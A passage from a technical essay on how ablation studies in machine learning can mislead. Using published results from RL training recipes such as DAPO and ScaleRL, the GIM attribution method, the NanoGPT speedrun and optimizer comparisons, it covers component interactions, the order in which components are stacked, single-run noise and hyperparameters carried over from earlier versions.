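The argument is weaker for the other components, such as how the loss is averaged or the rewards are normalized. One could defend any component by saying that it may help in other settings, so the argument needs tests in those settings, and the researchers report none for these components. The remaining evidence is the difference in B, which comes from one run per removal. Khatri and colleagues say that the margin of error for B is hard to estimate and don't give one. In their longest run, B ranged from 1.56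 to 1.70 depending on which part of the run they fitted. It ranged from 1.92 to 2.44 across four runs that differed in the number of answers per problem, although they describe those curves as essentially unchanged. Some of this spread arises because the fits with a higher B had a lower A, a trade-off that holding A fixed removes. Still, even the difference of 0.24 between CISPO and DAPO may not be much larger than the noise.

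The leave-one-out results also don't justify dropping several components together. CISPO limits the effect of distorted probability ratios and the precision fix reduces the distortion, so they may protect against the same fault. The recipe might then work with one of them removed but fail with both removed. No leave-one-out run removed both, so we can't tell from these runs whether the low ceiling would return.

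### Components that need each other

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found the reverse pattern in an interpretability method called GIM. GIM estimates which internal parts of a language model, or which input words, were responsible for an output. It starts from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each part changed slightly. Gradients can be misleading when parts interact, so GIM modifies the calculation in three ways.

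*Gradient normalization* corrects double counting. If a model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, the gradient counts that input's influence twice. In an example from Edin and colleagues, changing an input from 3 to 0 lowers the output by 180, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of 360. GIM therefore halves the gradient at such multiplications.

Layer normalization rescales the signals inside the model. When one signal weakens, this step amplifies the others and hides the drop, so GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant, a change called the *layernorm freeze*.

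*Temperature-adjusted softmax gradients* apply to attention, which moves information between positions in the text. If two positions carry the same information, the model can still use one when the other is removed, so neither seems important by itself. GIM spreads the attention weights more evenly when it calculates the gradient. Edin and colleagues devised this adjustment and took the other two modifications from earlier work.

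The test of GIM replaced the words it ranked highest with blanks and measured how far the model's output fell. A larger fall means a better ranking. The table below averages the results over five models and six datasets. The plain gradient method scored 0.38 and the full method scored 0.67.

| Modification | Gain when added alone | Loss when removed from the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient normalization | 0.11 | 0.30 |
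| Layernorm freeze | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Softmax adjustment | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sum of the three | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Actual gain from all three | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The gains from adding each component alone sum to less than half of the actual gain, while the losses from removing each one sum to one and a half times the actual gain. Under submodularity, the single additions would sum to at least the actual gain and the removals to at most the actual gain.

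With three components, the two designs together cover all eight combinations, which is enough to identify which components produce the synergy. Gradient normalization and the layernorm freeze gain 0.11 and 0.01 separately but 0.28 together, an interaction of +0.16. A team that tried the freeze first would see an improvement of 0.01 and probably discard the freeze, even though it adds 0.17 after gradient normalization.

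Removing the softmax adjustment has the least effect of the three. It lowered the score in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, raised it in nine and left it unchanged in four. Edin and colleagues also measured how far the output fell when they replaced the lowest-ranked words, where a smaller fall is better. Removing the softmax adjustment worsened that result by 0.03, compared with 0.27 for the freeze and 0.31 for gradient normalization. They conclude that each component contributes meaningfully. Their results support this strongly for the two borrowed modifications, which produce 97% of the gain in the first measure without the softmax adjustment, but only weakly for the adjustment itself. It may be more useful for finding important parts inside a model, which is GIM's main purpose, but Edin and colleagues ran the ablation on input words because that took less computation.

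### A data filter that helps only before reinforcement learning

Training stages can depend on each other in the same way. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect disagreements that people in a conversation haven't noticed. The model reads the conversation and writes multiple-choice questions, and a disagreement shows up when participants choose different answers. Its F1 score combines the share of its questions that reveal a real disagreement with the share of known disagreements it finds.

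The full method has two stages. In supervised training, the model imitates example questions written by a stronger model, after a filter has removed the questions that failed to reveal a valid disagreement. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own questions and receives its F1 score as the reward. Liu and colleagues tested the stages separately and together, with and without the filter:

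| Training | F1 with the filter | F1 without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | 31.3 |
| Supervised training only | 26.6 | 38.1 |
| Both stages | 51.8 | 43.8 |

Reinforcement learning adds 3.3 points to the untrained model and 25.2 points after supervised training on filtered examples. If the examples are unfiltered, it adds only 5.7 points, so most of the synergy between the two stages depends on the filter.

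The filter lowers the score by 11.5 points without reinforcement learning and raises it by 8.0 with it. Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the number of questions the model learns to ask. After supervised training on filtered examples, the model asks only 2.2 questions per conversation and finds 21% of the disagreements. Reinforcement learning raises these figures to 4.5 and 54%, and the questions also become more accurate.

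A team that built this system in stages, keeping only what helped, would probably miss the best version. It would test the filter after supervised training, see the score fall from 38.1 to 26.6, and leave the filter out. Adding reinforcement learning would then raise the score to 43.8, and the team would have no reason to try the filter again. A leave-one-out test on that system wouldn't help, because it only removes components the team kept.

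When Liu and colleagues removed reinforcement learning, they also expanded the supervised training from 300 conversations to the full set of 1,200, so the 38.1 and 26.6 come from systems that differ from the full method in two ways. This flaw makes the size of these effects uncertain. If the extra examples help, supervised training on 300 conversations would have scored lower, and reinforcement learning contributes even more than the table suggests. Its contribution is smaller than the table suggests if the extra filtered examples made the model too cautious.

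### A suite that only matched its best part

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) tested a software agent that tries to improve its own behavior while fixing bugs in real programs. The full suite combines eight algorithms, including one that learns which general strategy to follow, one that searches through small steps, and one that writes its own tests. The control used the same surrounding software with all eight algorithms switched off.

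The control solved 29 of 52 tasks, and the full suite solved 34. Adding each of the eight algorithms to the control separately changed the number of tasks solved by +1, +5, +2, −1, +3, +3, 0 and +1, for a total of +14. The full suite gained only 5, the same as the strategy learner alone. Sengupta interprets the gap between 14 and 5 as overlap between the algorithms, which would be right if these numbers were exact.

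These results come from single runs, and an accident shows how much such runs vary. A ninth algorithm, tested alone, was supposed to approve changes to the agent but never approved any, so the agent ran in the control's configuration. It solved 36 tasks, seven more than the control's 29. Sengupta correctly doesn't credit the algorithm with this result but keeps 29 as the baseline. Using the average of the two runs, 32.5, would reduce the suite's gain from 5 tasks to 1.5.

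The evidence for overlap is even more fragile, because the total of +14 subtracts the control's score eight times. If the control had solved 31 tasks instead of 29, the separate effects would total −2 and the suite's gain would be +3, so the algorithms would appear synergistic. The control's two runs differed by seven tasks, more than the two-task change that would reverse the conclusion. Researchers who compare a sum of single additions with a joint gain need to measure the baseline more precisely than any other configuration.

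Even with precise scores, this experiment couldn't determine which algorithms the full suite needs. The strategy learner might account for the suite's whole gain, or the other seven algorithms might reach 34 without it, as the other parts of ScaleRL reached the ceiling without the precision fix. Removing the strategy learner from the suite would distinguish these cases, but Sengupta tested the algorithms only by adding them.

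### The result belongs to the model tested

An agent's components often compensate for something that its language model does badly, so a better model may not need them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested two components of agents that write fast programs for graphics processors. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the last of these being the strongest GPT model available at the time. One component is a compact programming language that spares the model many low-level details. The other is guidance based on the hardware's theoretical maximum speed, which helps the agent decide what to try next.

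Each agent had 40 attempts at each of 59 problems. The table shows how many times faster each agent's programs were, on average, than those of the same model with neither component. The last two columns show the factor by which this speedup falls when one component is removed from the full agent.

| Model | Language alone | Guidance alone | Both | Loss without the language | Loss without guidance |
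|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | none |

With GPT-5, each component alone doubles the programs' speed, but removing either one from the full agent slows them by a factor of only 1.2. If the effects were independent, the two components together would make the programs 4 times as fast, but the measured speedup is 2.4. With GPT-5-mini, the overlap is smaller and the language remains essential. With GPT-5.2, adding the guidance to the language gives no further speedup. These figures may slightly overstate the effect of the guidance, because Hari and colleagues implemented it in two ways and used the better result for each model.

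They also ran leave-one-out tests on the parts of the guidance system, which has separate steps for analyzing the gap to the theoretical limit, choosing among ideas and summarizing what the agent learned, and a memory that carries lessons from one problem to the next. With the weaker model, GPT-5-mini, and no special language, removing any of these parts made the agent noticeably worse. With the stronger model, GPT-5.2, also without the language, no removal made a clear difference. Whether the parts appear necessary therefore depends on which model is tested.

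The effect of removing a component also depends on the agent's other tools. When Hari and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the special language, removing the analysis step still hurt, but the other removals had little effect. The language had replaced part of what the guidance system did. Removing the summaries also leaves the agent with no memory to carry forward. This removal was among the most damaging for GPT-5-mini without the language, but the result combines the effects of losing the summaries and losing the memory.

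Larger or stronger models don't always benefit less from a component. ScaleRL's precision fix was useful on Scout, the larger model, but almost unnecessary on the smaller one. A component's effect can also differ between models of similar size. Edin and colleagues found that removing the layernorm freeze lowered GIM's average score by 0.18 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but raised it by 0.08 on a Qwen model of the same nominal size.

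## Tables that stack components in one order

Many papers publish only a cumulative table, without an add-one-in or leave-one-out table. The cumulative table shows the total gain and how much each component added to the ones above it.

The table doesn't show what a component would add in another position. A method with five components has 120 possible orders, and the table shows one. Each component can be added to 16 different sets of the other four, which makes 80 marginal contributions, and the table shows five of them.

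### DAPO's five steps

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the recipe whose loss Khatri and colleagues replaced in ScaleRL, has a table of this kind. Yu, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach competition math to Qwen2.5-32B, a *base model* with 32 billion parameters, which had learned to predict text but had no further training to follow instructions or reason. Their baseline was GRPO, a standard method in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem (16 here), a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The score is accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high school competition.

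| Row | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 30 | – |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | 2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | 3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

*Overlong filtering* removes from the loss any answer that reaches the length limit of 20,480 tokens. The baseline penalizes these answers even if the reasoning up to that point was sound.

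*Clip-Higher* loosens the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. The usual limit is a factor of 1.2, so a rare token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token already at 90% is unaffected. Yu and colleagues raised the factor to 1.28 so that the model would keep trying unusual continuations.

*Soft overlong punishment* subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers longer than 16,384 tokens. The penalty grows steadily up to the length limit.

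*Token-level loss* gives every token the same weight. GRPO instead averages the loss within each answer and then across answers, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer.

*Dynamic sampling* discards any problem whose 16 answers are all right or all wrong, and draws others until the batch is full. The model learns nothing from such a problem because no answer beats the group's average.

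Dynamic sampling came last and has the largest gain, 8 of the 20 points, so a late position does not by itself make a component look weak. The table doesn't show whether dynamic sampling would also have gained 8 points in first place. If the components were submodular, it would have gained at least that much. But there are signs of synergy. When Yu and colleagues tried dynamic sampling in what they call a baseline setting, training reached the same performance in less time, though they don't say which other techniques that setting included. They also observed that the share of problems with only right answers grows during training, so dynamic sampling may have more of these problems to filter out once other techniques have improved the model.

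The ranking also depends on what counts as one component. Yu and colleagues describe four key techniques, counting the filter and the soft punishment as two forms of one technique for overlong answers. The rows for those two add up to 9 points, one more than dynamic sampling.

### The runs behind each row

Yu and colleagues report one score per row, without seeds or error bars. Each score averages 32 runs of the test, or 960 answers, which reduces the effect of random variation in a trained model's answers. If the answers are independent, the remaining standard error is at most 1.6 points for a score and 2.3 points for the difference between two rows. The gains of 1 and 2 points could therefore be noise even if training runs did not vary.

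Repeating the test doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Yu and colleagues warn that small differences in data or hyperparameters can grow into large differences in outcome during reinforcement learning. They list one set of training settings and don't say whether they retuned any from row to row.

Two members of the DAPO team reran the last three rows and published the results in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the training software they had used.

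| Components | Accuracy in the paper (%) | Accuracy in the reruns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| without token-level loss or dynamic sampling | 41 | 44 |
| with token-level loss only | 42 | 50 |
| with both | 50 | 52 |

The two components were added in the same order both times and together gained 9 points in the paper and 8 in the reruns, so their joint effect is fairly stable. But nearly all of the gain appears in the row for dynamic sampling in the paper, while most of it appears in the row for token-level loss in the reruns.

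The rerun that scored 44% ran on different processors and older software than the other two, which may explain part of the 6-point gain for token-level loss. verl's developers warn that one software option may lower a model's performance for reasons they haven't yet found. The 2-point gain for dynamic sampling is a better comparison because both runs used the same hardware and software, though each row still reports only one run.

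According to the same documentation, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because the filter overlaps with the soft punishment. The final system therefore lacks the component added in the table's first step, which has a gain of 6 points. The team must have dropped the filter in a later row, which therefore combines an addition with a removal. If that was the soft punishment row, its gain of 3 points measures the effect of replacing the filter with the soft punishment. In that case, if Clip-Higher adds the same 2 points without the filter, the soft punishment could add 9 points to a system with Clip-Higher and no filter.

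### Simpler recipes that did as well

He, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *JustRL* that researchers often test a new technique on top of an already complicated baseline, so nobody can tell whether it helps in its own right or fixes a problem that an earlier technique caused. They instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with Clip-Higher, in a single stage with fixed settings, and it averaged 54.9% on nine math benchmarks. ProRL-V2, a nine-stage recipe that started from the same model, reached 53.1% with about twice as much computation.

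He and colleagues then added DAPO's soft overlong punishment to this recipe, and accuracy on AIME 2024 leveled off at 50% instead of 55%. They attribute the lower accuracy to reduced exploration. Entropy, which measures how varied the model's next-token choices are, fell to about half its usual level. The two accuracy curves separated only after about 2,000 training steps, so a shorter ablation would have missed the effect.

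Next, He and colleagues kept the penalty and added a more lenient answer checker, which rejects fewer correct solutions. Accuracy leveled off at 45%, a second loss of 5 points. They conclude that both changes reduced accuracy. But they never tested the lenient checker without the penalty, so their ablation is a small cumulative table with the same limitation as DAPO's. The second loss is the checker's effect when the penalty is present. Without the penalty, the checker might be harmless or even useful.

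The size of these losses is also uncertain. He et al. show one training run per variant, and they report the plain recipe's accuracy on AIME 2024 as 52.6%, 55% and 58% in different places, perhaps because they scored different checkpoints. The large drop in entropy makes it more likely that the penalty has a real effect.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested common techniques separately on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used both base models and *aligned models*, which had already had further training. Three of the techniques come from DAPO:

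- Token-level loss helped base models. On aligned models, the older way of averaging usually did better.
- Clip-Higher helped aligned models. On base models it made little difference or did harm.
- Overlong filtering helped when the length limit was 8,000 tokens, and much less when it was 20,000.

DAPO started from a base model and had a limit of about 20,000 tokens. In that setting, these results favor token-level loss over the other two techniques, but it has the smallest gain of the three in DAPO's table, 1 point against 2 for Clip-Higher and 6 for the filter. Its position in the order could explain some of this, because Yu and colleagues introduced token-level loss partly to prevent long, low-quality answers, and the soft punishment was already discouraging long answers when they added it. Chance could also explain it, since token-level loss gained 6 points from the same position in the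 reruns.

Liu, Liu and colleagues then combined token-level loss with a new way of scaling rewards and called the result Lite PPO. The scaling compares each answer's reward with the others in its group but measures the spread of rewards over the whole batch. On base models, Lite PPO beat both GRPO and the full DAPO recipe in average accuracy on six math benchmarks. On the smaller model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving.

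Neither study refutes DAPO's table, because the experiments differ in too many ways.

| | DAPO | JustRL | Lite PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32 billion parameters, base | 1.5 billion, already trained on reasoning by a larger model's example | 4 and 8 billion, base |
| Answers per batch | 8,192 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Usual length limit (tokens) | 20,480 | about 15,000 | about 8,000 |
| Training problems | 17,000 | the same 17,000 | sets of 5,000 |

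Answer length matters most for the overlong punishment. He and colleagues' model began with answers of about 8,000 tokens and shortened them to between 4,000 and 5,000 without any penalty, so it had less need of one. DAPO's answers grew longer during training. The surrounding components also differed. In DAPO's table, the punishment was added to a system that still averaged the loss the older way. He and colleagues used the default GRPO settings of verl, which average over tokens, so their plain recipe probably contained token-level loss as well as Clip-Higher. Given these differences, the 5-point loss in He and colleagues' setting and the 3-point gain in DAPO's can both be correct.

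Lite PPO's win over DAPO also comes from comparing whole recipes. Lite PPO leaves out several of DAPO's components and uses a reward scaling that DAPO doesn't, so the result doesn't show which of DAPO's components are unnecessary. Liu, Liu and colleagues partly credit the win to leaving out overlong filtering, but in their separate tests the filter helped at their usual length limit.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

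*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight high-end graphics processors. Contributors usually start from the current record's code, so the list is a long cumulative table. The record time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 2.9 minutes in January 2025. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes.

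The table below shows a selection from the first 21 records.

| Record | Change | Time (minutes) | Minutes saved | Percentage saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | tuned learning rate, new position encoding | 45 → 31.4 | 13.6 | 30 |
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 6.5 | 21 |
| 11 | extra connections between layers, doubled learning rate | 7.8 → 7.2 | 0.6 | 8 |
| 12 | faster attention over longer texts | 7.2 → 5.03 | 2.2 | 30 |
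| 18 | lower cap on output scores | 3.57 → 3.4 | 0.17 | 5 |
| 21 | smaller batches | 2.992 → 2.933 | 0.06 | 2 |

Records 2 and 12 each cut training time by 30%, but record 2 saved six times as many minutes because it came when training still took 45 minutes. Measured in minutes, record 2 accounts for 32% of the total saving up to record 21 and record 12 for 5%. On a logarithmic scale, each accounts for 13%.

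Percentages are the fairer measure for changes that remove a fixed share of the work, but they can mislead in the opposite direction when a change removes a fixed amount of time. For example, eliminating a 3-second start-up delay saves 0.1% of a 45-minute run and 1.7% of a 3-minute run, so the same change looks much more valuable if it is added late.

The percentage savings also tend to fall over time, which the shrinking total can't explain. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, less than 2%. In mid-2025 the record fell by 20% in three months, about as much as Muon had saved, but *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes this to many separate improvements. Contributors may have found the most powerful changes first, so shrinking gains don't prove that later changes overlap with earlier ones, here or in any other cumulative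 table.

Small gains are sensitive to how the organizers measure time. After record 21, Jordan changed the timing rules and timed the record again. Its time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, an increase of 0.064 minutes, which is more than the 0.059 minutes the record had saved.

Jordan asks for enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss reaches the target. This is stricter than one run per row, but it shows only that the whole program reaches the target, not that each change within a record helps. Many records contain several changes. Record 20 combined five, including a new setting for one of the optimizers. Record 11 combined extra connections between layers with a doubled learning rate. The connections may have made the higher rate possible, or the old rate may have been too low, in which case a team could have gained part of the 8% without the connections.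 A run with only the doubled rate would help to distinguish these explanations.

The official descriptions may also leave out changes. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, had a language model summarize the code changes behind each record and checked the summaries by hand. The official description of record 2 mentions a tuned learning rate and a new position encoding. Their summary also lists a doubled batch size, a different learning-rate schedule and a new way of limiting the size of updates, so the 30% is the combined effect of all these changes.

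One change can also be spread over several records. Record 9 introduced a cap on the model's output scores, along with other changes, and record 18 saved another 5% by lowering that cap from 30 to 15. Someone who read only the row for record 18 would think this was a minor adjustment, but it may account for a large part of the cap's total benefit.

METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported from papers or libraries account for a speedup of 6.7 times, adaptations of existing work for 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun for 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31 times. But the comparison between the groups depends on when their ideas were added. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Most inventions were therefore added to a system that was already fast, and the figures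 don't show how much they would have helped in the early months.

METR also points out that the list omits ideas that failed. The search behind one row can be very large. Prime Intellect reports that in a related contest, which counts training steps, AI agents made about 10,000 runs while lowering the record from 2,990 to 2,930.

### Changing the order

The direct test of an order effect is to stack the same components in several orders and compare the tables. No well-known study seems to do this for a large training recipe, although some experiments come close.

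Zhao and colleagues reordered one component of the speedrun by accident. Record 7 was an upgrade of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, and it originally cut the time by 8%. When they reran the records, three times each, they didn't know which older version the first six had used, so they ran those with the upgraded library too. This moved the upgrade from seventh place to first, and row 7 no longer showed its gain. They don't report how much the upgrade sped up the earlier records.

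In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, Rupesh Srivastava (2025) deliberately added the Muon optimizer later than the speedrun had. In the speedrun, Muon was added in record 3, before most of the improvements to the network, and cut training time by 6.5 minutes (21%). Srivastava modernized the network first and then compared optimizers. Training took 10 minutes 15 seconds with Adam, the usual optimizer, and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a reduction of 4.1 minutes (40%). Adding Muon after the other improvements therefore saved a smaller number of minutes but almost twice as large a percentage of the training time.

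Most of the apparent effect of moving Muon may come from using a better version of it, rather than from synergy between Muon and the modern network. Record 4 refined Muon, and record 6 divided Muon's extra computation among the eight processors. The three Muon records multiplied the training time by 24.9/31.4, 22.3/24.9 and 13.1/15.2. The product of these ratios is 0.61, a 39% cut, close to the 40% in Srivastava's comparison.

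The match may be partly a coincidence, because Srivastava's two versions differ in more than the optimizer. The Adam version uses the same weights to read and predict tokens, while the Muon version caps its output scores. Srivastava found these differences hard to offset by tuning with the computing power available.

A team that has scored every combination of its components can work out every possible cumulative table without further runs. Edin and colleagues published enough scores to do this for GIM. Adding gradient normalization first, then the layernorm freeze and then the softmax adjustment would give gains of about 0.11, 0.17 and 0.01. Adding the freeze first, then the softmax adjustment and then gradient normalization would give gains of about 0.01, −0.03 and 0.30. The freeze has the largest gain in the first order but almost none in the second.

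GIM's modifications only change a calculation on a trained model, so testing all eight combinations takes little compute. DAPO's five components have 32 combinations, and testing them all would take 26 more training runs of a 32-billion-parameter model than its table required.

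## Settings tuned for an earlier version of the system

Even if a team tested all 32 combinations of DAPO's components, the results would depend on each run's training settings. Teams often tune these settings for one version of a system and reuse them for the others. Such *carried-over settings* favor the version the team tuned, so they can make a component look better or worse than it is.

### Two opposite biases

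Let v(S, h) be the average score of the system with components S at settings h. The *tuned score* of S is the best score it reaches at any settings:

w(S) = max over h of v(S, h)

Let h(S) be the settings at which S reaches this score. In a *retuned comparison*, each system uses its own best settings, so the retuned gain from adding component i is w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S).

Suppose a team tunes the system without i, then adds i and keeps the old settings. The larger system cannot score higher at these settings than at its own best ones, so

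v(S ∪ {i}, h(S)) − w(S) ≤ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S)

Now suppose the team tunes the system with i, then removes i and keeps the settings. This time the smaller system has the unsuitable settings, so

w(S ∪ {i}) − v(S, h(S ∪ {i})) ≥ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S)

Adding a component at the old settings therefore understates the gain it would show if both systems were tuned, and removing it at the full system's settings overstates that gain. In each case, the error equals how much retuning would raise the untuned system's score. It is zero only if the carried-over settings are best for both systems.

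Readers can't tell from the layout of an ablation table which bias it has. A team may finish its method, choose the final settings, and then run every row of a cumulative table at those settings. Although the table is laid out as a series of additions, its last row overstates the last component's contribution, as removing that component from the full system would. Each earlier row compares two systems that are both run without their own best settings, so it can overstate or understate the contribution of the component added.

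Many components also add new settings, such as the weight of an added loss term. If a team tunes only the new settings and leaves the shared ones unchanged, the first inequality still holds, because the search covers only some of the larger system's possible settings.

### A learning-rate example

Suppose a baseline reaches its best score of 60 at a certain learning rate. Adding a component raises the best score to 65, at a learning rate two doublings higher. At any other learning rate, each system's score drops by 2 points times the square of the number of doublings from its best rate.

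| Learning rate | Baseline | With the component | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's best | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| One doubling higher | 58 | 63 | 5 |
| Two doublings higher | 52 | 65 | 13 |

With the rate retuned for each system, the component adds 65 − 60 = 5 points. Adding it at the baseline's rate lowers the score by 3 points, while removing it at the larger system's rate lowers the score by 13. The middle row matches the 5-point gain only because its rate is halfway between the two peaks and the scores fall equally fast on both sides.

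A team that keeps a component only if it improves the score would discard this one after a single run. A second run at twice the learning rate would have scored 63, and the team would have kept it. Another team that started with the full system and removed the component would call it essential.

Carried-over settings can also create interactions between two components. Suppose components A and B each add 5 points to the tuned score and double the best learning rate.

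| Learning rate | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each system's own best | 60 | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| Baseline's best | 60 | 63 | 63 | 62 |
| Full system's best | 52 | 63 | 63 | 70 |

The components' gains add up if the team retunes every system. At the baseline's learning rate, the first component added gains 3 points and the second loses 1, because the learning rate is off by a factor of two after the first addition and a factor of four after the second. A team that keeps only components that improve the score would therefore keep whichever it tried first and discard the other.

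At the full system's learning rate, removing either component lowers the score by 7 points, for a total of 14. If the baseline is tuned separately, the joint gain is only 10 points, so the components look synergistic. If the baseline runs at the full system's rate, the joint gain is 18 points, so they look redundant. Comparing the sum of removals with the joint gain is therefore risky unless the paper reports how the settings were chosen for every run, including the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each of their Transformer swaps, so their results are less exposed to this problem than most.

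### Exact tuning, one metric and no noise

The inequalities assume that the team found the best settings for the system it tuned. If the baseline's settings are poor, testing a component at those settings can overstate the component's value. In the first example, a team that inherited a learning rate four times the best value for its baseline would measure a gain of 13 points from adding the component.

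They also assume that the team tunes settings on the same metric it reports. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) show how far two metrics can diverge. They compared seven optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights, on diffusion models, which learn to generate images or text by reversing gradual corruption. On pictures of faces, the training loss differed by only 1.8% between the best and worst optimizers, but a standard measure of image quality ranged from 6.3 to 15.3 (lower is better). The rankings by loss and by image quality were slightly negatively correlated. Settings that minimize the loss may therefore produce worse images than other settings would, so neither inequality has to hold for image quality.

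To save computation, Bolatov and colleagues searched for settings using runs at 20% of the full length, then retrained each winning configuration at full length with three seeds. This is a common shortcut, but the best settings for a short run may not be the best for a long one. Ten of their selected values were also at the edge of the range searched, so better values may lie outside it.

The inequalities apply to average scores, but in practice a team picks the best of several noisy results, which inflates the score more for the system that received more trials.

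### When the old settings no longer fit

In *Learning to Design RNA* (2018), Runge, Stoll and colleagues trained a program to design RNA molecules that fold into a given shape. They then added a component that let the program keep learning while it worked on each new shape. Continued learning made no difference on two benchmarks, where the program solved 68% and 83% of the targets either way, and on a third the share fell from 100% to 99%. Runge and colleagues had tuned 14 settings for the network and its training, but only for the version without continued learning. They reused those settings for the other version and say that this might explain why it did no better. The experiment therefore can't show whether continued learning is useless or would have helped with settings tuned for it.

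Two members of that team later studied the problem directly. Stoll, Franke and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Across Developer Adjustments*, built eight tests in which a developer changes a learning algorithm after tuning it. The changes included a new learning-rate schedule and a different kernel, the function a support vector machine uses to compare examples. One strategy kept the best old settings and tuned only the new ones. They compared it with a standard search that started from scratch on the changed algorithm and ran for 10, 20 or 40 trials. In a large share of runs, the strategy did not reach the standard search's average performance, even with ten times as many trials.

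The design of the tests explains part of this failure. In four of the eight tests, the change introduced no new settings, so the strategy could only repeat the old ones and extra trials couldn't help. Those four tests still match what happens when a team adds a component and changes nothing else.

The old settings were a useful first guess. When Stoll and colleagues tried them first and then searched all the settings as usual, they reached the target 1.2 to 2.6 times faster on average than when they started from scratch.

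### Tuning one setting at a time

A full search quickly becomes impractical. Eight settings with five possible values each have 390,625 combinations. A team can instead try each value of one setting, keep the best, and move on to the next. A pass through all eight settings takes about 40 runs, and the team repeats the passes until no single change helps.

This search can stop short of the best combination. In the invented example below, it starts at 60. (*Weight decay* is a setting that shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step.)

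| | Weight decay unchanged | Weight decay halved |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate unchanged | 60 | 58 |
| Learning rate doubled | 57 | 64 |

Either change alone lowers the score, so the search stops, even though making both changes would raise it to 64. A team that keeps a component only if it improves the score has the same problem with synergistic components. A search that stops early underestimates w(S), so a comparison of two systems favors the one whose search ended closer to its best score.

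*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) used this kind of search to compare AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, with ten alternatives. Earlier papers had claimed that such alternatives train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

The sweeps had three stages:

1. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, the researchers began near the settings that each optimizer's inventors had recommended. They changed one setting at a time and accepted a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. For AdamW, this covered eight settings, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size.
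2. They identified the settings whose best values changed with the size of the model or the amount of data, and swept only those in six further combinations of size and data.
3. They fitted formulas to the results and used them to predict good settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

The first stage guarantees only that no single change gives a clear improvement. Two changes that each lower the loss by 0.002 would both fail the test, even though they might pass it together.

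### How much of the speedups survived

Wen, Hall and colleagues measured speedup by dividing the amount of text AdamW needed to reach a given loss by the amount the other optimizer needed. None of the alternatives was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternative was only about 1.1 times as fast, and it no longer improved the model's results on other tests. With the most training data, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% on ten such tests and the Muon model 67.0%.

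Much of the claimed advantage over AdamW came from weak baselines. Several earlier papers used AdamW with a learning rate taken from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only that rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the alternatives. The paper introducing SOAP, one of these alternatives, was among the few that tuned AdamW separately. Its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen, Hall and colleagues measured.

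Giving every optimizer the same settings would not have fixed this. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer with a similar design, so using either value for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. Small tuning errors also changed the ranking. In one comparison, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value removed its lead over MARS, another optimizer.

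Bolatov and colleagues found a similar pattern on diffusion models after giving each optimizer the same search procedure. No optimizer clearly beat tuned AdamW on two of their four tasks, and on a third the gains were at most 0.3%. Muon clearly won on the fourth, which used a set of news sentences. Their version of Muon scales its updates to match AdamW's, which is supposed to let researchers reuse AdamW's learning rate. But the best rate they found for Muon was ten times AdamW's on two tasks and a tenth of AdamW's on another, although they searched a narrower range for Muon there.

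### The dispute over larger models

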